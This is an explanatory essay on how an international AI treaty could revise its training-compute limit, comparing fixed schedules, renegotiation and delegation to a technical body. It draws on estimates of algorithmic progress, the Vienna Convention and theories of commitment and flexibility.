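# Changing the compute limit in an AI treaty: fixed schedules, renegotiation and delegated authority

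## What a compute limit is and three ways to change it

A compute limit is a cap on the amount of calculation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have drafted international treaties based on such a cap. The researchers want to prevent, or at least delay, AI systems too capable for people to control. They cap calculation because governments can count it.

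The right compute limit changes over time. Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less compute, so a fixed limit becomes less strict every year. Research on making AI safe might also succeed, and the same limit would then forbid work that no longer needs to be forbidden. A treaty therefore needs a way to change its limit. Drafters can write the changes into the treaty in advance, leave each change to negotiation between governments, or give the decision to a technical body.

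### What the number counts

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model does well at its task. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A compute limit applies to the total number of these operations, not the number per second. The law article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed.

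According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Performing 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) in a week would therefore take about 5,300 of these chips.

Developers can work out the total training compute before they start. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

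### Why draft treaties limit computation

Treaty drafters are worried about how capable AI models become. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, has published one of the most detailed drafts and would have preferred to limit capability directly. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the draft limits compute instead because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain.

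Outsiders can also check how much computation a training run used. Large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the companies that rent them out already count chip-hours to bill their customers. Heim and Koessler point out that such a company can verify a total without seeing the developer's code or data. This may be the measure's most important feature for two governments that distrust each other.

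Computation roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation that goes into a model and the size of its prediction errors. A developer who uses less computation with the same methods gets a worse model, so it is hard to stay under the limit without losing capability.

The qualification "with the same methods" is important there. Computation correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with danger, but each correlation is loose. Heim and Koessler, who favour using computation in regulation, still call it "only a very crude proxy" for risk.

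Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that develops language models, makes the objection more strongly, arguing that better data, better architectures and further tuning after the main training run all raise capability without a matching rise in computation. One of its examples is that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performed worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. Computation also depends on the amount of training text, and Llama's developer used far more of it, but the rule of thumb above still puts Llama's total at only about a fifth of Falcon's, roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP against 4 × 10^24.

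That is a problem for a compute limit. But Llama 3 came out seven months after Falcon 180B, and comparisons between models released at different times are mostly evidence against a limit that never changes, and less against measuring compute at all.

Other gaps would remain no matter how often the parties revised the limit. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that tuning and similar techniques can improve a finished model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would, usually with around 1 per cent of the computation originally used to train it. A model can also do better by using more computation on each answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Specialised biology models, some of which could help with weapons, need about a hundredth of the computation of general ones and would fall below most limits.

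A treaty could use a measure other than raw computation. Capability tests are one option, but they come after training, and developers can game them. Another is "effective compute", which corrects the raw total for improvements in method, much as economists correct prices for inflation. In principle, a limit in those units would adjust itself. But researchers haven't agreed how to calculate it, and checking it may require access to a company's trade secrets, so Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. Raw computation is used because it is easier to count than the alternatives. That is a decent reason to choose it, but also a reason to expect that the limit will need revising.

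### Prohibition and monitoring

An AI treaty can prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, called the compute limit. It can also set a lower monitoring threshold. Runs between the threshold and the limit may go ahead, but they must be reported, approved or inspected.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a compute limit of 10^24 FLOP and a monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. If a training run falls between the two numbers, the developer's government must report it beforehand and give the treaty's technical staff access to its code and data.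 American and Chinese inspectors must also approve the run in writing on site, and the technical staff can order a pause if the model starts to look worrying. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited, with exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Sixteen Nvidia H100s, a newer chip than the A100, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. This is also the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities. The compute limit is low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but training them further would face a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP.

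Critics and defenders of computation as a measure often have different consequences in mind for a model that exceeds the limit. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look. They say that computation alone should generally not determine what precautions a developer must take, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, other things being equal. A prohibition at 10^24 goes against both pieces of advice. It would prevent a harmless model above the limit from being built, while a monitoring threshold would only require the developer to spend some time on paperwork.

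The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. If the worst outcome is irreversible, a closer look after training comes too late, so the limit has to block some harmless models as well. A reader who doubts that premise will find it absurd to block them. On either view, setting the limit wrong does more harm under a prohibition than under a filter, so the procedure for correcting it matters more.

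The drafts also propose very different initial thresholds. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed the proposals and found a ten-thousandfold range, from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) to 10^25 FLOP in the proposal of the campaign group PauseAI. Some of the spread is because the proposals attach different consequences to their thresholds, but nobody should expect the first number in a treaty to be right.

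### Why the number may have to move both ways

Tightening means lowering the compute limit. The case for it is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that reduces the computation needed for a given capability. One widely used estimate is that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the treaty is signed would match the capability of a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run on the day of signing. Drift is this growing gap between what a fixed limit was meant to prevent and what it still prevents. Scher and colleagues would slow drift by also banning research into better training methods. If that ban worked, the limit would need tightening less often, but governments would have to police research as well as chips.

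Relaxing the limit means raising it, and the main reason to do so is better knowledge. Regulators set cautious limits because they don't know which models are dangerous, so Heim and Koessler expect thresholds to rise as understanding improves. Society may also get better at coping with a given capability, for instance by hardening its computer networks. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their restrictions entirely, including a safety research field with a years-long record of solving the relevant problems. They think this could take decades.

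Some reasons to change a threshold apply only to monitoring thresholds or only to prohibitions. As chips get cheaper, more universities and small firms can afford a run of a given size. Each run is no more dangerous than before, but inspectors have more runs to inspect. This is a reason to raise a monitoring threshold, but it has little bearing on a prohibition.

Delay can also do more harm when the limit needs tightening than when it needs relaxing. If the parties tighten too late, someone may train a dangerous model, and others can copy it. If they relax too late, they lose benefits for a while but can partly make up for them later. This suggests a procedure that tightens quickly and relaxes slowly. But a government that expects the limit only to go down has less reason to join.

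### Three procedures and three tests

Under scheduled revision, the treaty already specifies future changes to the limit when governments sign it, either as dates and amounts or as a formula. For example, a treaty might start with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and divide it by three on each anniversary. Everyone would know the future limits in advance, and governments would not have to agree on each change, but the drafters would have to guess the pace of AI progress, which has surprised most people who tried to predict it.

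A formula that follows events can reduce the guessing, but not every formula suits a prohibition. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that stays at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. That could work well for a reporting rule. Under a prohibition, however, the largest model would stop growing, so the threshold would stop rising too.

Under renegotiation, the parties must agree on each change, either at a review conference or in a new treaty. Governments keep control of the rules that bind them, which should make them more willing to join, but any of them may be able to delay or block a change that the evidence clearly supports.

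Under delegated revision, a secretariat, commission or expert board decides whether to change the limit, using powers set out in the treaty. Such a body can act on technical evidence within weeks, but governments may be reluctant to let it decide something that so closely affects their security and industry.

Real treaties mix these three methods. A conference of the parties might decide on changes by majority vote and bind the parties that voted against them, which is between renegotiation and delegation. A schedule might run unless an expert board stops it. In every mixture, much depends on the default rule, which determines what happens to the limit if the parties do not agree on a change. If the old number stays, drift continues and parties that prefer a loose limit only have to stall. If the limit tightens automatically, parties that want it looser have to persuade the others.

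The comparison uses three criteria. Credibility is how far parties can expect the limit to be kept and changed as promised. Speed is the time between new evidence and a new binding limit. Political buy-in is the willingness of governments and legislatures to join, ratify and remain in the treaty. These criteria conflict, most obviously when a procedure is fast because it leaves governments out.

### The law of changing a treaty

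A government usually joins a major treaty in two steps. It first signs, which expresses support and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, and later ratifies, which binds it. The legislature often has to approve the treaty before ratification. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must consent before the president can ratify.

Articles 39 to 41 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the general rules for changing a treaty. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the provisions as customary law.

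Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 covers treaties with many parties. Every party has the right to be notified of a proposed amendment and take part in negotiating it, but the amendment binds only those that accept it. Suppose three countries have a limit of 10^24 FLOP and two of them ratify an amendment that lowers it to 10^23. The third may go on training up to 10^24, and in their dealings with it the other two are also bound only by the old limit. A compute limit can't easily work with different obligations for different parties, as many treaties can, because a single dangerous model trained in the third country would defeat the limit's purpose.

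Article 41 lets some of the parties modify a treaty among themselves, as long as they don't harm the rights of the others or undermine the treaty's purpose. A few cautious countries could use it to bind one another to a stricter compute limit, but a group of countries almost certainly couldn't use it to exempt one another from the existing limit.

These are default rules, however, and Article 40 applies only "unless the treaty otherwise provides". Drafters can put a technical number in an annex and give the annex its own amendment procedure. A vote might change the number for every party, or a change might take effect after some months for every party that hasn't objected. Governments usually have to go back to their legislatures to amend the treaty itself. But they consented to adjustments of the annex when they ratified its procedure, so international law doesn't require them to ratify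 each one, though domestic law may require further steps. Delegated revision depends on such a clause, while a schedule needs no later act of consent.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No treaty that limits training computation is in force. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist. The closest the two leading AI powers have come is an agreement to talk, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. There is therefore no record of how often a compute limit changed or which governments withdrew over it.

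We can use measurements of AI progress to estimate how fast the compute limit would have to change, but not whether governments would change it. The theory of treaty design addresses the second question by working out when states keep promises and why they delegate power, but its answers are only as good as its assumptions about what states want. The history of other treaties shows what states actually did, including whether they kept to schedules and reached agreement at conferences. Most of those treaties dealt with things that change more slowly than AI, such as weapons, chemicals or fish stocks, so a procedure that was too slow for them is very probably too slow for AI, while one that was fast enough for them may still fail.

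Export controls and domestic AI laws are the closest comparisons in subject, because officials have already had to revise computing thresholds under them. But those officials didn't need the consent of rival states, which is the hardest part of changing a treaty limit. The draft AI treaties contain proposed procedures for changing the limit, but no government has yet had to accept one.

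## Measurements: how fast a fixed limit goes out of date

Let g be the factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability each year. The larger g is, the faster a fixed compute limit goes out of date. Published estimates of g run from about 1.6 to 60. Some of the disagreement is noise, but much of it arises because researchers measure different kinds of progress, only some of which would continue under a treaty.

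### Estimates from published models

Most researchers estimate g from models that developers have already released. They need to know when each model came out, how capable it is and how much computation went into it. Developers often keep the amount of computation secret. Capability is also hard to compare over long periods, because models soon get nearly everything right on any given test.

The familiar figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

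The figure is now mostly of historical interest. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the main training run, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The calculation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls this "clearly false" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. He cites a critic who thinks the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

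*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of outgrown tests by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 2.65.

They then estimated g in two steps. First, they looked at families of models that a developer had built with the same methods but different amounts of computation. On average, multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168. Second, they calculated how much the best models' scores rose each year beyond what extra computation could explain, which was 0.297. To gain 0.297 from computation alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, so g is about 6.

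The first step is the weakest because only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The original Llama gives a g of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Once statistical error is included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different.

Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, he found the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed falls 16-fold a year. When he weighted the lines by how much he trusted them, the average was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Each line rests on only two to eight models, and the individual rates run from twofold to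 30,000-fold a year. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments that a method with such scattered results wasn't reliable. He also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. But he agreed that 3 was too low for what Scher was measuring. Both forecast how far the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall over a year, and their answers, 20-fold from Scher and about 13-fold from Shah, were close by the standards of this field.

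Ho's current best guess, in his essay for Epoch AI, is 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Estimates from experiments

Researchers can also train old and new kinds of model side by side. This avoids guessing how much computation a company used, but researchers outside the big companies can afford to train only small models.

The newest experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), combined openly published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Going from the 2019 method and text to the 2025 ones made training about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57-fold a year. Better text on its own raised efficiency 12-fold, and better methods 3.7-fold.

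Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), got almost the same rate from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Contestants' records are consistent with a 1.61-fold gain per year since 2019. The contest keeps the text constant, so none of the gain comes from better data.

These figures are much lower than 6 or 16, probably in part because some improvements raise efficiency more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which takes more computation to reach. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that the switch alone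 raised efficiency about 350-fold. With the other improvements they studied, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

That is a long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP. Ho finds the general argument persuasive but still describes the method as "heroically extrapolating". His own guess of 10 is higher than 2.1, and better data and post-training might account for the difference.

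### How long a hundredfold gap lasts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets a monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and a compute limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundred times higher. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP on the day of signing takes 10^24/g^t after t years. It falls to the monitoring threshold when g^t = 100, which happens after t = ln(100)/ln(g) years.

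| g | Basis of the estimate | Time for the computation needed to halve | Time for the gap to close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small experiments | 18 months | 10.2 years |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 11 months | 6.2 years |
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, models to 2023 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, combined tests | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
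| 10 | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |
| 16 | Scher, median | 3.0 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 2.0 months | 1.1 years |

After that time, anyone could train a model as capable as those the treaty prohibited at signing, without telling anybody. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP at signing likewise comes within the 10^24 limit after the same number of years, so monitoring small runs more closely wouldn't solve the problem.

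Some of the drift happens before the treaty takes effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it proposed the limits. If g is 6, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took 6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP when the institute proposed them.

Negotiators can't use the calculation to predict when the treaty will stop working, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model takes. With a g of 6, they have just under four years if a dangerous model takes 1,000 times the limit at signing, and about 15 months if it takes ten times the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a further stage, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model and no limit on computation is workable.

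### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher's rates measure catch-up, meaning how soon after someone reaches a capability someone else can reach it with less computation. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, for a given amount of computation. Catch-up can be much faster because a follower already knows that the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on text the leader's model has written.

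Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests, but used only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth as much. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a figure of about threefold a year, but for the fall in the cost of running models rather than training them, after removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique of this literature, warns against treating the match with the training estimates as confirmation.

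Catch-up progress probably matters to a treaty first, and frontier progress later. Because the draft leaves older, stronger models in use, developers working under the limit could learn from them and might catch up at roughly Scher's rates. After that, they would have no stronger models to learn from. Developers can also catch up without copying. DeepSeek-V3 was the best openly available pre-trained model of its time and used a tenth of the computation of Llama 3, the next best. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes this to changes in the model's design.

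So drift under the treaty might be fast for a year or two and then slow down. The institute doesn't think the models that existed when it wrote the draft are dangerous in the relevant sense. If the institute is right, the slower frontier rate matters more for preventing superintelligence. The catch-up rate matters more to anyone worried about existing capabilities spreading to more people.

### What a count of training FLOP misses

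Qwen3-30B-A3B also shows why training computation is an incomplete measure. It writes many more words per answer than the older model, so it needs more computation when it is used (inference).

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rely heavily on computation at inference. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough trade-off in which ten to a hundred times more training computation can cut the computation needed at inference tenfold. If the trade-off works as well in reverse, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP for training could use ten times more computation on each answer and match a model trained with 10^25 or even 10^26 FLOP.

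How much this undermines a limit depends partly on what inference costs. Scher thinks the cost is too small to stop anybody dangerous, and cites an experiment in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that costs matter for the hardest tasks models can now do. Barnett points out that a dangerous task that takes a lot of inference may need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. But a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, which inspectors could easily miss.

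Post-training is further training that turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant or a better reasoner. Single techniques can bring large gains, but Epoch AI found no reliable yearly rate because companies publish too little about how much computation they use for post-training. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it. This gap is serious because Patel and Han attribute much of the past two years' progress to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers.

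Old models make this worse for the draft treaty. Developers could still add up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training to them, so each new technique would improve the strongest models in the world. Revising the limit on new training runs wouldn't affect those models.

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and used 3 per cent of the computation. The usual count of computation covers only the small model's training, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them, arguing that developers will always use existing models to build new ones. Scher's argument is the better one for a treaty that leaves the old models in use.

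A treaty could count the larger model's computation towards the smaller one's total. Inspectors would then have to find out whether a developer had used a larger model, which companies often don't disclose. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reach existing capabilities, but according to Epoch AI it doesn't give a developer capabilities beyond what the largest training runs have already reached.

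Number formats are a smaller problem. Developers can do arithmetic with less precise numbers, which makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations. This doesn't make a model more capable for the same number of FLOP, but it lets a smaller cluster reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time, which helps anyone trying to hide a run. Gundlach estimates that all the improvements in the training contest that saved time without saving FLOP, including lower precision, made training only about 1.1 times faster between 2024 and 2026. The contest's starting software was already well optimised, so earlier gains may have been larger. A treaty should still define the operations it counts, since a limit that mentions only floating-point arithmetic would leave out training with whole numbers.

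### Would these rates hold under a treaty?

Developers made this progress while they were free to do research and could use more computation every year. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A treaty would stop that growth and might restrict research too.

Ho and colleagues offer one way to estimate how much progress would slow if computation stopped growing. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale. With computation held constant, better methods and data would still add about 0.3 points a year. At those rates, a jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three and a half years instead of two, which is a short delay for a treaty meant to last decades.

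But this calculation assumes that improvements are worth the same at every scale, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test that. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that looks like a steady flow of inventions came from a few old ones that became more useful as developers used more computation. They give the example of "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word. As these models get larger, their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. In that case, developers under a fixed limit would keep the gains they already had at that scale but could not get more by using more computation.

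A limit could also slow discovery. Some ideas help only in large models and others only in small ones, and researchers who can't do large runs will find it harder to tell which are which. And much of the improvement in training text has come from filtering the same collection of web pages more carefully, which can't continue indefinitely.

Progress would probably continue anyway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities stagnate once computation stops growing, but suggests that researchers facing a long-term limit might get better at using small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Patel and Han found their 12-fold gain from better text in runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the draft's monitoring threshold, and no plausible compute limit would prevent research at that scale. Ho notes that capabilities improved over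 the year before his essay without much growth in training computation.

The draft treaty therefore restricts research directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says monitored runs would probably have to use methods from a "whitelist" of those that existed before the agreement. Barnett, who works there, thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Few people can advance the field, so inspectors might track and regularly interview them. But researchers could move to countries outside the treaty, and a government that won't let inspectors into its military data centres is unlikely to let them into its secret research programmes. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring researchers will achieve much less.

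No government has yet combined a compute limit with a ban on AI research, so there is no direct evidence of their combined effect. The closest substitutes are the small experiments and the training contest, where g was about 1.6. At that rate, the gap would take about ten years to close. Researchers in those cases could still publish freely and borrow ideas from companies with enormous clusters, so an effective ban might push g below 1.6. If a treaty limits compute but not research, the gap would probably close in two to four years, and perhaps sooner while developers are still catching up with older models.

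### What a treaty body could measure

A treaty's technical staff could estimate g better than anyone can today, because they would have data that companies now keep secret. Under the draft, they would know exactly how much compute each declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used. They could also ask how much of that compute went to post-training and whether the model had learned from a larger one. If they gave all these models the same tests, they could draw Scher's lines with far less guesswork.

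Staff could also train their own models. Ho and colleagues' estimate is uncertain largely because we don't know how much capability extra computation adds. Training a few series of models, each using the same method at different sizes, would reduce that uncertainty. Staff could then repeat a fixed task every year, as in the training contest, and record how many FLOP the best permitted methods need. The contest uses only eight H100 chips. A useful version for a treaty would have to include larger runs, since the rate of improvement at 10^19 FLOP may be a poor guide to the rate at 10^24.

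Governments would also want early warning if progress sped up. Ho and colleagues tested a method for this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the rate of improvement within two or three months. However, the method also gave false alarms in an average of 38 per cent of simulations where the rate had not changed. On real data, it found that the rate of improvement had nearly doubled from April 2024. Because false alarms are so common, an alarm is a reason to investigate, but letting it change the limit automatically would be reckless.

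Declared runs and public methods don't include what a secret laboratory has discovered, so the measured g would be a minimum. Governments would also argue about which tests to use. Patel and Han used fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and say that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers. If g determines the limit, a government that wants a looser limit will favour tests on which progress looks slow.

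## Theory: commitment, flexibility and delegation

Even if a treaty's staff could measure progress perfectly, governments would still have to cut the limit when the measurements showed that a cut was needed, and by then some would have reasons not to. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied why governments abandon plans they sincerely made, and how treaties can allow for change without collapsing. Their work was mostly about inflation, tariffs and coffee quotas, so only some of it applies to a compute limit.

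### Promises that governments will want to break

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but the planner will no longer want to follow it when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a government that does not want houses built on a certain flood plain. If people believed the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

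In their two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The public makes its first decision with the second policy in mind. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ can no longer affect x₁, so it picks the π₂ at which

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that could commit itself at the start would add a term to the left-hand side for the effect of π₂ on x₁:

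(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

On the flood plain, x₁ is the decision to build houses and π₂ is the decision to build levees. The extra term matters because people build houses only if they expect levees. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that, surprisingly, this problem arises even in a society of identical households. Treaty parties with identical aims could have the same problem.

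Data centres could create the same problem as the houses. Suppose a treaty promises to cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in three years. A company that doubts the promise builds its business around models of 10^24 FLOP. When the date arrives, the cut would ruin the company and cost jobs, so its government asks for a postponement. The company's doubt has therefore helped to break the promise.

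A promise to relax the limit can also fail. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so a government is tempted to withdraw the protection it promised. Similarly, a country might move its chips into monitored facilities in return for a promise that the limit will rise in five years. Once the chips have moved, the other parties have less reason to raise the limit.

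Kydland and Prescott recommend simple, easily understood rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. They would also make the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after a two-year delay.

This is a good argument for scheduled revision, since a rule like "divide the limit by three every year" is very simple. But a two-year delay on changes would be very harmful if the limit turned out to need faster tightening. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, the limit would be 36 times too high by the end of the delay. A treaty could apply the delay only to relaxing the limit, where waiting usually does less harm.

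The argument also fits a treaty less well because Kydland and Prescott have in mind a government that can bind itself through its own legislature, while no authority stands above the parties to a treaty. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. A schedule therefore binds only as long as at least one party insists on it and the others would rather comply than leave.

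Elections make it harder to commit to a fixed schedule. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, study negotiations in which one government may lose office, and point out that its successor may not honour what it signed. Leaders who had no part in writing a ten-year schedule would have to carry out most of it. With renegotiation, the leaders who agree to a cut are more likely to be the ones who carry it out.

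### Room for surprises

Kydland and Prescott say that their argument for rules holds even if policymakers know what their policies will do. Negotiators of a compute limit would know very little about what it would do, given that estimates of yearly progress run from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

The political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that this kind of ignorance puts governments in a dilemma. If they lock themselves into an agreement, it may turn out worse for them than they expected, but if they stay out, they lose the benefits of cooperation. A flexible agreement lets them escape the dilemma, so Koremenos and colleagues expect agreements to be more flexible when governments are more uncertain about the state of the world. They call this a conjecture because they argue for it informally and do not prove it.

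"The Rational Design of International Institutions" distinguishes two kinds of flexibility. Adaptive flexibility lets a government deal with an unusual problem while the agreement stays as it is. Transformative flexibility lets the parties remake the agreement, for instance by negotiating a new one when it expires. A compute limit needs something in between. The parties would have to change the limit every year or so, which is too often to treat as an exception, but they would not want to renegotiate the rules on inspections and membership each time.

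*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models planned renegotiation as a way to learn. Governments sign without knowing who will gain most, watch what happens, and then divide the gains again. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they benefit from a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise reduces this benefit, because governments that can't tell what the agreement caused learn little that helps them renegotiate.

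Governments do seem to behave this way. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested a related model on a random sample of agreements from all four major issue areas in international relations. Governments used limited durations more often when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less often when a limited duration was more burdensome. This is decent evidence of what governments choose, but it doesn't show that the procedures they choose work well.

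Experience would resolve only some of the uncertainty about a compute limit. After a few years the parties would know much more about the rate of progress, the cost of inspections and which countries' companies had suffered. They would know little more about how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, because the treaty would have stopped anyone from training one. So experience could settle how fast to tighten the limit as methods improve, but leave governments as divided as before about whether the original limit was right.

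Koremenos and colleagues expect that uncertainty will also make governments seek more power to block decisions, since a veto protects them from decisions they can't foresee. This is probably the hardest problem in designing a compute limit. Nobody knows how fast AI will progress, so the limit has to be easy to change, but the same uncertainty will make each government want the power to block changes.

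Vetoes do less damage when a treaty has fewer parties. Each additional party slows renegotiation and gives one more government the chance to hold up a deal until it gets a larger share. Koremenos and colleagues mention that commodity agreements among about 40 countries are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the seven G7 countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes a treaty between China and the members of NATO, which would have 33 parties. The United States and China could agree on the compute limit first, but the other 31 would have to accept that arrangement.

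Flexible terms can also make a treaty easier to sign. Koremenos and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that governments bargain harder over a longer-lasting deal because they will have to live with the result for longer. Negotiators would have to bargain over all ten years of a ten-year schedule at once, while a two-year limit would leave most of that bargaining until later.

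According to the law article *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to become more powerful gives up a chance at better terms later when it accepts provisions that make leaving harder. A country that was behind in AI but catching up would therefore prefer short agreements and frequent renegotiation, whereas the leader would want to fix the terms while it was ahead.

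### Paying for an exception

A treaty can also let a government break a rule temporarily without withdrawing. Trade agreements usually contain an escape clause that allows a country to restore a tariff when imports suddenly threaten an industry.

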